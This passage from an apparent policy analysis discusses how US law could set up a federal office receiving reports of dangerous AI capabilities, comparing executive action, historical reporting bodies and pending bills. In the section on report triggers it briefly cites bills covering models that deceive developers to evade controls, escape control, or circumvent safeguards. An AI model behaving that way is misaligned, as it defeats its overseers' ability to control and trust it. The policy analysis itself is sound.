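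Officials also told the companies that they would not test open-weight models for now. Anyone can download and modify these models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, likewise reported an exemption for cheaper open models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that open models increase competition and help defenders, and that early restrictions would leave the market to a few companies with closed models.

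Despite these benefits, the exemption removes the review where timing matters most. A company cannot recall copies of an open model if someone discovers a danger after release, whereas it can restrict access to a closed one. Agencies would therefore have to test an open model before release for their findings to be of much use.

The Congressional Research Service had warned that the framework could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria for covered models were too narrow or if the review was too short. The agencies have since chosen criteria that exclude a whole class of models, however capable they are.

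Taking part may also have drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies could face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, details that O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep out of capability reports. Collecting those details in federal systems would also make the systems more attractive to hackers.

Pressure to publish the framework grew in the fall. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left- and right-leaning groups that wanted the framework released. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview, which gave the large companies at the preview an advantage in preparing for a review.

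The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether participating developers may share their models with foreign governments.

### The dispute over licensing

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly says in Gao's report that the program is voluntary in name, but that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

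Two events in June are the strongest evidence for this view. Commerce used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner's access individually, according to Gao. A developer that needs official approval for each customer is in much the same position as one that needs a license.

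Trump wrote in the order, however, that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory system of licensing, preclearance or permits. The Congressional Research Service also reads the order as stopping short of formal licensing. Open-weight developers can release their models without going through the framework. The two June events happened before officials had finished the framework, so they are poor evidence of how it works in practice.

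The clause against licensing protects developers less than it seems to. It prevents officials from citing that section of the order as authority to require licenses. It does not stop Commerce from restricting a model under export law, and the order's closing provisions prevent developers from enforcing the clause in court. A lawsuit claiming that the policy was binding in practice would need evidence of how officials treat companies that refuse, and the framework's secrecy makes that evidence hard to get.

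The framework is voluntary in law, but on balance, developers of the most capable closed models have good reason to treat it as compulsory because of how the government has used its other powers. The clearest test would come if a developer released a covered model without offering access first. If the government did nothing, the case for calling the system a form of licensing would be much weaker.

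The dispute matters to a coordinator because pressure can make developers more likely to participate but less candid. A developer might hand over its model to avoid an export restriction without volunteering worrying results from its own tests. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and called for public rules written with Congress. Publishing the criteria would help because developers could then judge what a report might lead to before submitting it.

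### The Super Intelligence Force

In August, no single official was in charge of the government's dealings with AI developers. Gao reports that the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary jointly led the work. A developer with an urgent finding could reasonably have called any of the three.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, headed by the Director of National Intelligence, on social media on October 4. He had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that the Force has four leaders in all and that Trump did not say what powers it would have or who would oversee it.

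The Force's assignment is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (quoted in Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). This is broader than Gold Eagle's work and could include biological risks or loss of control. But Geller found no sign that CISA is involved, although CISA helps run Gold Eagle and has the closest ties to infrastructure operators. If the Force received a report about a model that could attack the electricity grid, it would need CISA's help to warn the operators.

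The Force has already told companies to disclose incidents. Trump could bring it closer to being a coordinator by directing it in writing to accept capability reports as well and by naming the agencies that must act on those reports.

### What speed gained and what the lack of a statute cost

The executive route was fast. Gold Eagle opened six weeks after Trump signed the order, and officials declared the framework complete less than three weeks later. By early December, the serious frontier AI bills in Congress had not become law.

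Gold Eagle moved that quickly partly because it built on earlier work. The team behind VINCE has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, CISA already had a program that used VINCE, and Congress had written the 2015 information-sharing act to encourage companies to share. A coordinator for all dual-use capabilities would start with much less, because no comparable platform brings together AI developers, virologists and nuclear specialists. An order with the same 30-day deadline would probably produce a contact address and a small staff.

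Some of the order's weaknesses come from the lack of a statute. Trump could not extend the 2015 act beyond December 11, widen its protections to cover a model's biological test results, or appropriate new money for Gold Eagle. The order also gives the government no power to require developers to report, and the next President can revoke it.

The other weaknesses are choices that Trump could reverse with another order. He could publish an unclassified version of the framework, include open-weight models, name one agency to run Gold Eagle and bring in the health and energy departments. The framework's secrecy is therefore weak evidence that a coordinator needs an act of Congress. A statute could still require publication even if the President preferred to keep the framework secret.

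## How earlier federal reporting offices were created and how long they lasted

Gold Eagle is less than six months old, too recent to be evidence of whether an office without a statute can last. Older federal bodies are a better test of O'Brien and colleagues' advice that Congress assign the coordinator's job. The six below all collected or reviewed other parties' sensitive information.

| Body | Founded by | Later statute | Where its information came from | What happened |
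|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Crimes Enforcement Network | Treasury order, 1990 | 2001 | Reports that banks must file, plus government records | Became a permanent bureau |
| National Counterterrorism Center | Executive order, August 2004 | December 2004 | Intelligence from other agencies | Became a statutory center |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order, 2021 | None | Voluntary cooperation after major cyber incidents | Lost all its members in January 2025 |
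| Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council | Homeland Security decision, 2006 | None | Voluntary exchanges with infrastructure operators | Closed in March 2025; successor announced in June 2026 |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Agreement between two agencies, 1975 | None | Voluntary reports, mostly from aviation workers | Reached 50 years of operation in April 2026 |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Statute, 2004 | Not needed | Records of intelligence agencies | Lost its quorum in January 2025 |

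Six well-known cases cannot show how often each kind of office survives. The list omits offices that closed quietly. Congress also tends to legislate for offices that already have support, so an office that lasts after getting a statute might have lasted without one. The three failures all came in the first two months of one administration, so they are not independent. But a single case can disprove a general claim, such as that an office without a statute cannot outlive the presidency in which it began.

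### Two offices that Congress later wrote into law

Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady created the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in April 1990 under a general power to organize the department, and it still exists. The founding order, the Treasury Department's *Establishment of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (1990), gave it a job much like the proposed coordinator's. FinCEN would bring together financial reports and other records, analyze them and alert the law enforcement agencies able to act. It could borrow experts from the customs service, the tax service, bank regulators and private industry.

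When Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady created FinCEN by order, the Bank Secrecy Act already required banks to report certain transactions, so FinCEN had a steady supply of reports from its first day. An AI coordinator created by a similar order would have no such supply unless the government also required reporting.

FinCEN operated under departmental orders for eleven years, through three presidencies. It even gained regulatory authority in the 1990s by merging with another Treasury office, according to its own timeline. Congress put it in statute with the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001. The U.S. Code section *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* cites Brady's order by number and makes the office a Treasury bureau, so a Secretary can no longer abolish it by issuing another order.

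The 1990 order already included many of the duties in the statute, such as running a government-wide data service and identifying new methods of money laundering. Congress mainly made the office permanent and strengthened its claim to funding. PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §310* lists authorized funding of $136 million for fiscal 2021 and $35 million a year for fiscal 2023 through 2026. An authorization only permits Congress to provide money, and the listed amounts stop with the fiscal year that ended in September 2026.

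President George W. Bush created the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) by executive order on August 27, 2004, and Congress put it into statute 16 weeks later. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks had recommended creating it. The NCTC absorbed a smaller center that was already combining agencies' reports on terrorism. The White House's *Executive Order 13354* (2004) allowed the NCTC to receive, keep and pass on information from federal, state and local governments.

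The statute followed on December 17. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Counterterrorism Center* finds the missions in the two documents largely consistent. The main change was in the chain of command. Bush had put the center under the Director of Central Intelligence, and Congress moved it to the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The center's director now reported to the President on planning operations and to the Director of National Intelligence on intelligence work.

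The center is evidence that an executive order can prepare the way for a statute, though Congress acted too soon to show how long the center would have lasted under the order alone. ODNI's *National Counterterrorism Center*, an official history, describes Bush's order as the foundation for the later law. A President could likewise set up a voluntary coordinator while Congress worked on a bill, and the bill's drafters could correct any problems that had arisen.

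However, Congress passed both statutes after September 11. FinCEN had operated for more than a decade before Congress gave it one as part of the response to the attacks. A coordinator created by order might also lack a statute until a disaster made legislation urgent, which would defeat much of the purpose of an early warning office.

### Bodies that ended with a memo or a notice

In Executive Order 14028 (2021), President Biden directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. Greene (2025), who led the team that drafted the order and later served on the board, describes its record in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* The board completed three reviews in about three years. The best-known review found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into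 its email service, and Microsoft's chief executive responded by telling all staff to put security ahead of other priorities.

The board could not compel anyone to cooperate. Microsoft cooperated anyway, but Greene doubts that every company would and recommends giving the board a limited subpoena power that requires outside approval. Greene thinks this power would make companies less likely to resist, even if the board never used it.

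On January 20, 2025, an acting Secretary of Homeland Security removed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then investigating how hackers linked to China had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Trump did not revoke Biden's order, but by September the administration still had not appointed new members, so nobody was left to carry out the order. Unfilled seats are therefore a risk to a body created by executive order, as well as revocation.

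Greene considers the board's close connection to CISA perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. The board sent its recommendations to the Secretary through CISA's director. When the telecommunications companies needed help in late 2024, they feared that CISA would share what it learned with the board, which might then criticize them publicly. Greene spent months assuring them that CISA would not. The companies were more comfortable talking to criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than to CISA, whose only mission was defense.

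A coordinator could have the same problem if its host also published reviews of developers' failures. An order can reduce the risk by keeping the two jobs in separate offices and barring the reviewers from the coordinator's files. Greene favors moving the board's staff out of CISA, perhaps to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council lasted much longer. Companies in each sector had their own council, and the relevant agencies had another. Because Homeland Security had exempted the arrangement from the open-meeting rules, the two councils could meet privately to discuss threats and agree on recommendations. Four Presidents kept it, including Trump in his first term. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended it in March 2025.

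The Department of Homeland Security confirmed in January 2026 that it was working on a replacement for the forum, according to FDD (2026). In June it announced the new body, ANCHOR-CI, which CyberScoop reports will fill a similar role. The department needed no new statute to replace the forum, which is an advantage of executive action. But operators had gone about 15 months without one, and an AI coordinator that disappeared for that long could miss several generations of models.

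### Boards that a statute did not protect

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in the same 2004 act that covered the National Counterterrorism Center. The board checks whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy. In Trump's first week back in office, the White House asked the board's three Democratic members to resign, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The President then removed them, leaving one member on a board that needs three for a quorum.

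Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) discusses the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board together with the Cyber Safety Review Board. Only the privacy board had a statute, yet both lost the ability to do their main work within days of each other. The statute preserved the privacy board's legal existence, so a later President can fill the seats without recreating it. That difference was small in practice, because Biden's cyber order, the basis for the Cyber Safety Review Board, also remained in force.

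The 1950 law that founded the National Science Foundation also created the National Science Board, which helps set the foundation's policies. The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026) reports that every sitting member was dismissed in 2026. Congress can also let a statute expire, as it has repeatedly done with the 2015 information-sharing act.

The bodies that lost their members were boards or committees of appointees, whom one official could dismiss in a day. FinCEN and the National Counterterrorism Center have permanent staff, and other agencies use their work every day. This also favors making the coordinator an ordinary staffed office, whether executive action or legislation creates it, and having defender agencies rely on its work. Permanent staff offer only partial protection, as CAISI's troubles in 2026 showed. A statute could protect the office further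 by specifying its duties, funding and leadership, and by requiring it to keep operating while the director's post is vacant.

### How the aviation system began

The Aviation Safety Reporting System is the closest precedent for a coordinator that relies on voluntary reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others use it to report hazards and mistakes that have not caused an accident. It began after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on December 1, 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early.

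NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning everyone else. An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability and tells only its own staff similarly leaves other companies and the government unwarned.

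The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, opened its own reporting program in spring 1975. The program received no reports in six months, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive them.

Pilots had reasons to distrust the FAA. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA program for reporting near collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The agency withdrew its promise of immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the agency abandoned the program. Many people in aviation also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for a study of near collisions.

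The FAA therefore made an agreement with NASA, which had no power to punish pilots. The FAA provides most of the incentives and funding, and NASA receives and analyzes the reports. Both agencies relied on general powers in their existing statutes. The new system opened on April 15, 1976. An early summary, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, counts 1,464 reports and 130 alerts about possible hazards in the system's first quarter.

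NASA's involvement was probably the main reason for the increase, but the FAA also agreed to keep airlines' names and aircraft models out of the database to win the support of pilots' and controllers' organizations. Those organizations then recommended the system to their members. A government that appointed a neutral recipient for AI reports without negotiating with developers and researchers might get a weaker response.

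### What NASA does with a report

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA sends it to the responsible agencies with the reporter's name attached. Otherwise, an analyst may phone the reporter for more detail before removing names and other identifying information.

The reporter's name and address are on a detachable strip, which NASA stamps and returns as proof of filing. NASA ordinarily keeps no copy of the strip, and it destroys the original report after processing. The FAA and the public see only the version without names. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the official guidance on the system, records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

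NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so it alerts an organization that can, such as an airport or an FAA office. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. The remaining reports are still useful because researchers can search the database for patterns. A coordinator for AI capability reports would need a much higher proportion of urgent reports to justify its cost, because a specialist may need days to assess each report.

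### The limited immunity and the dispute of 1979

The FAA makes two promises to people who report. The first is that it will not use a report, or anything learned from it, to punish someone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. This promise is the firmer of the two because it is in a regulation.

The second promise helps a pilot whose mistake the FAA discovers in some other way. The agency may still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

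- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

These conditions are in the FAA's guidance document, which by its own terms does not have the force of law.

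The immunity was originally broader. If anyone reported an incident in time, the FAA waived punishment for everybody involved. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to end the waiver but keep reporters anonymous. Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the waiver had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

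Supporters of the waiver accepted that some people abused it but disputed how much damage this did. Eisenbraun writes that Congressman John Burton attributed about 28 percent of the blocked cases to the FAA's failure to ask NASA in time whether a report existed. In a sample of about 3,300 FAA inquiries, only 175 matched a report. Pilots' and controllers' groups also warned that people would stop reporting because they would not trust the FAA to respect their anonymity.

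Burton's House subcommittee held a hearing in April and planned another. Bond then negotiated a compromise that limited the waiver to people who could prove they had filed the report. The FAA also put the use restriction into its regulations. Congress protected the system without passing a law because the prospect of a second hearing got the FAA to resume negotiations.

People kept reporting after the immunity was narrowed. The system received more than 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s and 106,087 in 2023. Changes such as growth in aviation and easier electronic filing probably explain much of the rise, but the record shows that a reporting system can succeed without promising immunity to everyone involved in an incident.

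### Why the aviation system has lasted, and what a coordinator could copy

Pilots still get protection from penalties, and the FAA still learns about hazards that nobody would otherwise admit to. The system is also cheap. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing for paperwork approval, puts the yearly contract for processing aviation reports at about $3 million. That is roughly $24 for each of the 126,000 reports expected, though it leaves out some of NASA's own costs.

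About 107,000 of those reports would come through airlines, which forward what their employees have already told them. Only about 19,000 people a year would file directly with NASA, so the total overstates how many choose to report to NASA rather than to their employer. The airlines' participation still helps the system last, because it has become part of their normal safety work.

Its users have also defended it. When its paperwork approval came up for renewal in 2025, some feared that the government would use the review to make cuts. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that officials described the review as routine. NASA received 640 comments and summarized them as overwhelmingly supportive. FAA's *NASA Reporting* also credits an advisory committee of aviation groups that helped shape the program from the beginning. These are plausible reasons why the system has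 survived, although no comparison can separate their effects.

A coordinator could copy the use restriction, the industry's role in the design and the rule that crimes are not protected. Making reports anonymous would be much harder, because only a few companies build frontier models and a detailed test result might identify the developer. Defender agencies would also often need to know which model was involved. Anonymity would be more useful to employees and independent researchers, provided few details in the report pointed to them.

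The aviation waiver also has no direct equivalent for developers. A pilot who reports a mistake may avoid a penalty for breaking a rule, but a company that discovers a dangerous capability has usually broken no rule. It fears a new restriction like the one on Fable 5. The government cannot sensibly promise to do nothing about a dangerous model, but it could promise to verify the report first, consult the developer and choose the least restrictive response that deals with the danger.

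CAISI would also be less independent of enforcement officials than NASA is of the FAA, which belongs to the Transportation Department. If CAISI received capability reports and the Bureau of Industry and Security kept its enforcement powers, both would answer to the Commerce Secretary, who signed the letter restricting Anthropic's models. Commerce could write rules to keep the bureau out of CAISI's files, but developers would have to trust the Secretary to leave those rules in place. Putting the coordinator in another department would copy the aviation design more closely but would separate the coordinator from CAISI's testers.

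## Writing the statute

Congress could keep the coordinator separate from export enforcement and stop a later Secretary from undoing the arrangement. It would also have to decide who must report, what they must report, how soon, and what happens if they do not. The nearest precedent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (the 2022 act), under which no private company has yet filed a compulsory report.

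### The 2022 act and its unfinished rule

President Biden signed the 2022 act on March 15, 2022. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to tell CISA about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. Neither duty was in force on November 10, 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). At that point, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

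The delay comes from the law itself. Congress left CISA to define by regulation which companies and incidents the duty covers, and the duty starts only when the final regulation takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version.

The draft would cover an estimated 316,244 organizations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026). Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes companies' complaints that the draft's definition of an incident would flood CISA with minor reports and that the draft did little to align with their other reporting duties. CISA scheduled more meetings with industry for the spring, but a lapse in its department's funding delayed them. It held them in June, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein,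 Skeath and Leslie, 2026). The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still under review when Mascellino wrote.

An AI rule could move faster because it might cover ten companies instead of 300,000. But definitions would probably be harder to agree on, since cybersecurity agencies have far more experience with intrusions than anyone has with dangerous AI capabilities. Congress can limit the delay by putting a working definition in the statute and having the reporting duty start on a fixed date, even if the agency has not finished its rule.

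The 2022 act is lenient with companies that do not report, and itself sets no fine. CISA first asks for the information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce. A company that defied the court would be in contempt. CISA can also pass evidence it obtains by subpoena to regulators and prosecutors, so a company is better off reporting on time.

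### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, six House members, three from each party, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft. On July 23, the six members introduced some of its provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

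Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is closer to the coordinator idea. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25 with no cosponsors, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The fourth proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to submit models for government testing before release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

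| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Discussion draft | House bill, in committee when introduced | House bill, in committee when introduced | Senate bill, in committee when introduced |
| Recipient | Director of CAISI | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Commerce Secretary | Energy Department |
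| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations and $50 million in revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations | Developers that Commerce designates | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations |
| Does discovering a capability trigger a report? | No | No | Yes | No, but the government tests the model |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 7 days | No incident deadline |
| Daily penalty | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Up to $2 million | At least $1 million |
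| Expiry | CAISI section ends after 3 years | None | None | 7 years |

None of the four has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The Great American AI Act would also write CAISI into law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that this language comes from the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, a long-running bipartisan bill. That bill has not become law on its own either.

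Congress could also create the coordinator through the defense authorization act, which it passes every year. The fiscal 2021 act included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which the Great American AI Act would amend to establish CAISI. The fiscal 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models, but that team serves the military's own use of AI and would not give civilian agencies a reporting channel. Industry groups already want this year's act to renew the 2015 information-sharing act, and Congress could add a short section creating a coordinator to the same bill.

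### Which office, and who must report

Moran's bill names only the Commerce Secretary, who could give the job to CAISI or to the Bureau of Industry and Security. This gives the Secretary flexibility, but a developer would not know whether its report would go to scientists or export enforcement officials. The Great American AI Act avoids this uncertainty by naming CAISI's director.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates a new Under Secretary who would receive reports, write the rules and license outside auditors. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This puts the recipient of reports close to the people who can punish, the arrangement pilots rejected in 1975. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2024 Senate bill, would also have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in Commerce.

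The statute also has to require the office to pass reports on. Moran's bill allows the Secretary to share reports with other agencies but does not require it. The FRONTIER Act limits access to staff with a specific need to know, and its reporting section names no defender agency. Either office could lawfully receive a report about a biological weapon and not tell the health department. The statute should name the defender agencies and set a deadline for forwarding urgent reports.

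Most of the bills use computing power to determine who must report, and that test would miss the virus-design tool in O'Brien and colleagues' second case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If better training methods produced equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

Moran would give Commerce 180 days to set thresholds based on capability, which could cover the virus tool. But only developers that Commerce has designated would have to report, so nobody would have to if Commerce missed its deadline, as CISA did. Congress could combine the two approaches by covering every developer above a computing threshold from a fixed date and letting the office add smaller developers later.

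### What triggers a report

The FRONTIER Act requires a report after a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

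A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

In the cyber case from 2024, a company discovers partway through training that its model can break into infrastructure without human help. None of the four triggers applies, because nobody has stolen the model and it has harmed no one. The largest developers would have to send Commerce a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, so the finding might arrive a quarter late. An outside auditor might report sooner, because it would have seven days to warn Commerce when a new capability makes its last assessment wrong. But only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an outside auditor.

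Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report capabilities that could materially help someone attack important software or infrastructure, or acquire chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They would also have to report near misses that ended well only by luck. The drafting needs work, however, because the seven-day reporting period starts when reportable activity "has occurred", and a capability does not occur on a particular day. The period should start when the developer obtains the test result.

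The bill could also produce far too many reports. Any behavior suggesting that a model is trying to circumvent safeguards or deceive its operators would trigger one, however minor the behavior. Suppose a model handles ten million tasks a day and tries to get around a safeguard in one task per million. Its developer would have ten reportable events a day, or 3,650 a year, more than three times the highest estimate of the coordinator's total yearly reports. The proposed staff of 15 could spend little more than seven person-hours on each.

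The sponsors of the Great American AI Act seem to have noticed a similar problem. Their June draft counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as an incident, which would include every time a user succeeded in getting a forbidden answer. They left this trigger out of the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later.

Congress could base a narrower trigger on the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer would have to file a capability report whenever it found that a model had crossed one of these thresholds. Developers already understand their own thresholds, and each crossing would produce one report however often the model used the capability. But a developer could set its thresholds too high, so the office would need the power to set minimum standards, a power the Act gives the Under Secretary.

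### Deadlines and contents

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how long it is. The Great American AI Act gives a developer 15 days after it "discovers" an incident, so a cautious company could keep investigating and postpone the discovery. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours start when the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief, a trigger that is harder to manipulate.

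A short deadline risks inaccurate reports because early results from dangerous-capability tests are often wrong. The best solution is probably a brief notice within 72 hours, followed by full results a few weeks later. Moran's bill has a version of this, with an initial report, supplements as facts emerge and faster reporting of imminent dangers.

If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act require the developer to report it to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The ordinary duty to tell Commerce applies "except as provided" in that clause, so a developer could argue that it need only tell the law enforcement agency. That agency might not know how to respond to a model that had escaped control, so urgent reports should go to the coordinator as well.

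None of the bills follows O'Brien and colleagues in excluding architecture, training data and training methods from reports. The FRONTIER Act and Moran's bill call for basic details, such as the date and a description of what happened, but let Commerce add anything else it considers necessary. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lets the Energy Department demand a model's code, training data, weights and architecture.

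Testers sometimes need that material, but a reporting office rarely does, so a statute could bar the coordinator from collecting it in routine reports. The statute should leave a narrow exception, because a defender agency may occasionally need to know, for example, whether a particular biological dataset gave the model its ability and is freely available.

### Penalties and emergency powers

A fine of $1 million a day is a far stronger incentive to report than the 2022 act's subpoena or the $10,000 fine under Section 705. If the trigger is vague, the fine is also a strong incentive to report everything. Congress could reduce over-reporting by fining only companies that knowingly or recklessly fail to report, and by protecting those that make a reasonable judgment and record their reasons.

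Moran would let the Commerce Secretary impose fines after a hearing inside the department. Developers would probably challenge those fines under *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the 2024 ruling on the right to a jury. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of that risk by having the Attorney General sue in court.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers could affect developers' candor more than its fines would. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for 90 days on a full finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

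A developer would therefore know that a report might lead to a suspension, but it would also know the test, the time limit and how to appeal. Anthropic knew none of these when it received the Fable 5 letter in June. Predictable powers are probably better for a company deciding whether to report than the present mixture of voluntary programs and surprise export controls.

### Money, oversight and an expiry date

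The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal 2029, ten times its present budget. It also lets the center collect fees from large developers and spend them without waiting for Congress to appropriate them. The fees are more dependable, because Congress may never appropriate the authorized money. The center could also pay technical experts up to the Vice President's salary, well above normal federal pay.

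Large developers would pay registration fees under the FRONTIER Act too, but the fee clause does not allow Commerce to spend the money. Without such permission, federal fees normally go to the Treasury. Moran's bill provides no funds.

For oversight, Moran would have the Secretary tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about any imminent danger within 48 hours. Congress would learn quickly, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. The list also leaves out the senior minority member of every committee. The FRONTIER Act requires only an annual summary without company names, starting in January 2028. A better statute would give all members annual statistics and give the leaders of both parties prompt classified briefings on the few most serious reports.

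An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider the law, but Congress has let both the Defense Production Act and the 2015 information-sharing act lapse. Another danger is that only part of a law might expire. The Great American AI Act would end the section establishing CAISI after three years, while a separate section sends developers' reports to CAISI's director. Unless both sections ended together, companies would owe reports to an office with no legal basis. Congress could instead make the office permanent and put the expiry date on the definitions, which are much more likely to become outdated.

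### Amodei's outline and the objections to it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a broader law. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

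Evaluators inside a company would make it harder to hide a capability, and the waiting period would give defender agencies time to act on a report. The power to block training would discourage reporting, because a developer that reports a worrying result partway through a run could have the run blocked. The outline also covers only frontier developers, so it would not apply to the maker of a small biological tool.

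David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The objection is that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would stop smaller rivals from catching up. This has some force against compulsory evaluators and waiting periods, which are expensive, but much less against a duty to report, because filling in a form costs little compared with training a frontier model. A law could also exempt smaller companies from the costly duties, as the FRONTIER Act does by requiring ongoing outside assessment only of the very largest.

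### State reporting duties and the dispute over overriding them

While Congress debates, states have already passed laws requiring reports. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the office receives confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of models, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law.

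If a federal act did not preempt these laws, a developer could obey them all, because none forbids what another requires. The developer might then have to file four reports, on four schedules, about one stolen model. The paperwork would be a small burden for companies of this size. It would be more serious that four offices, with different levels of security, held details of the same weakness.

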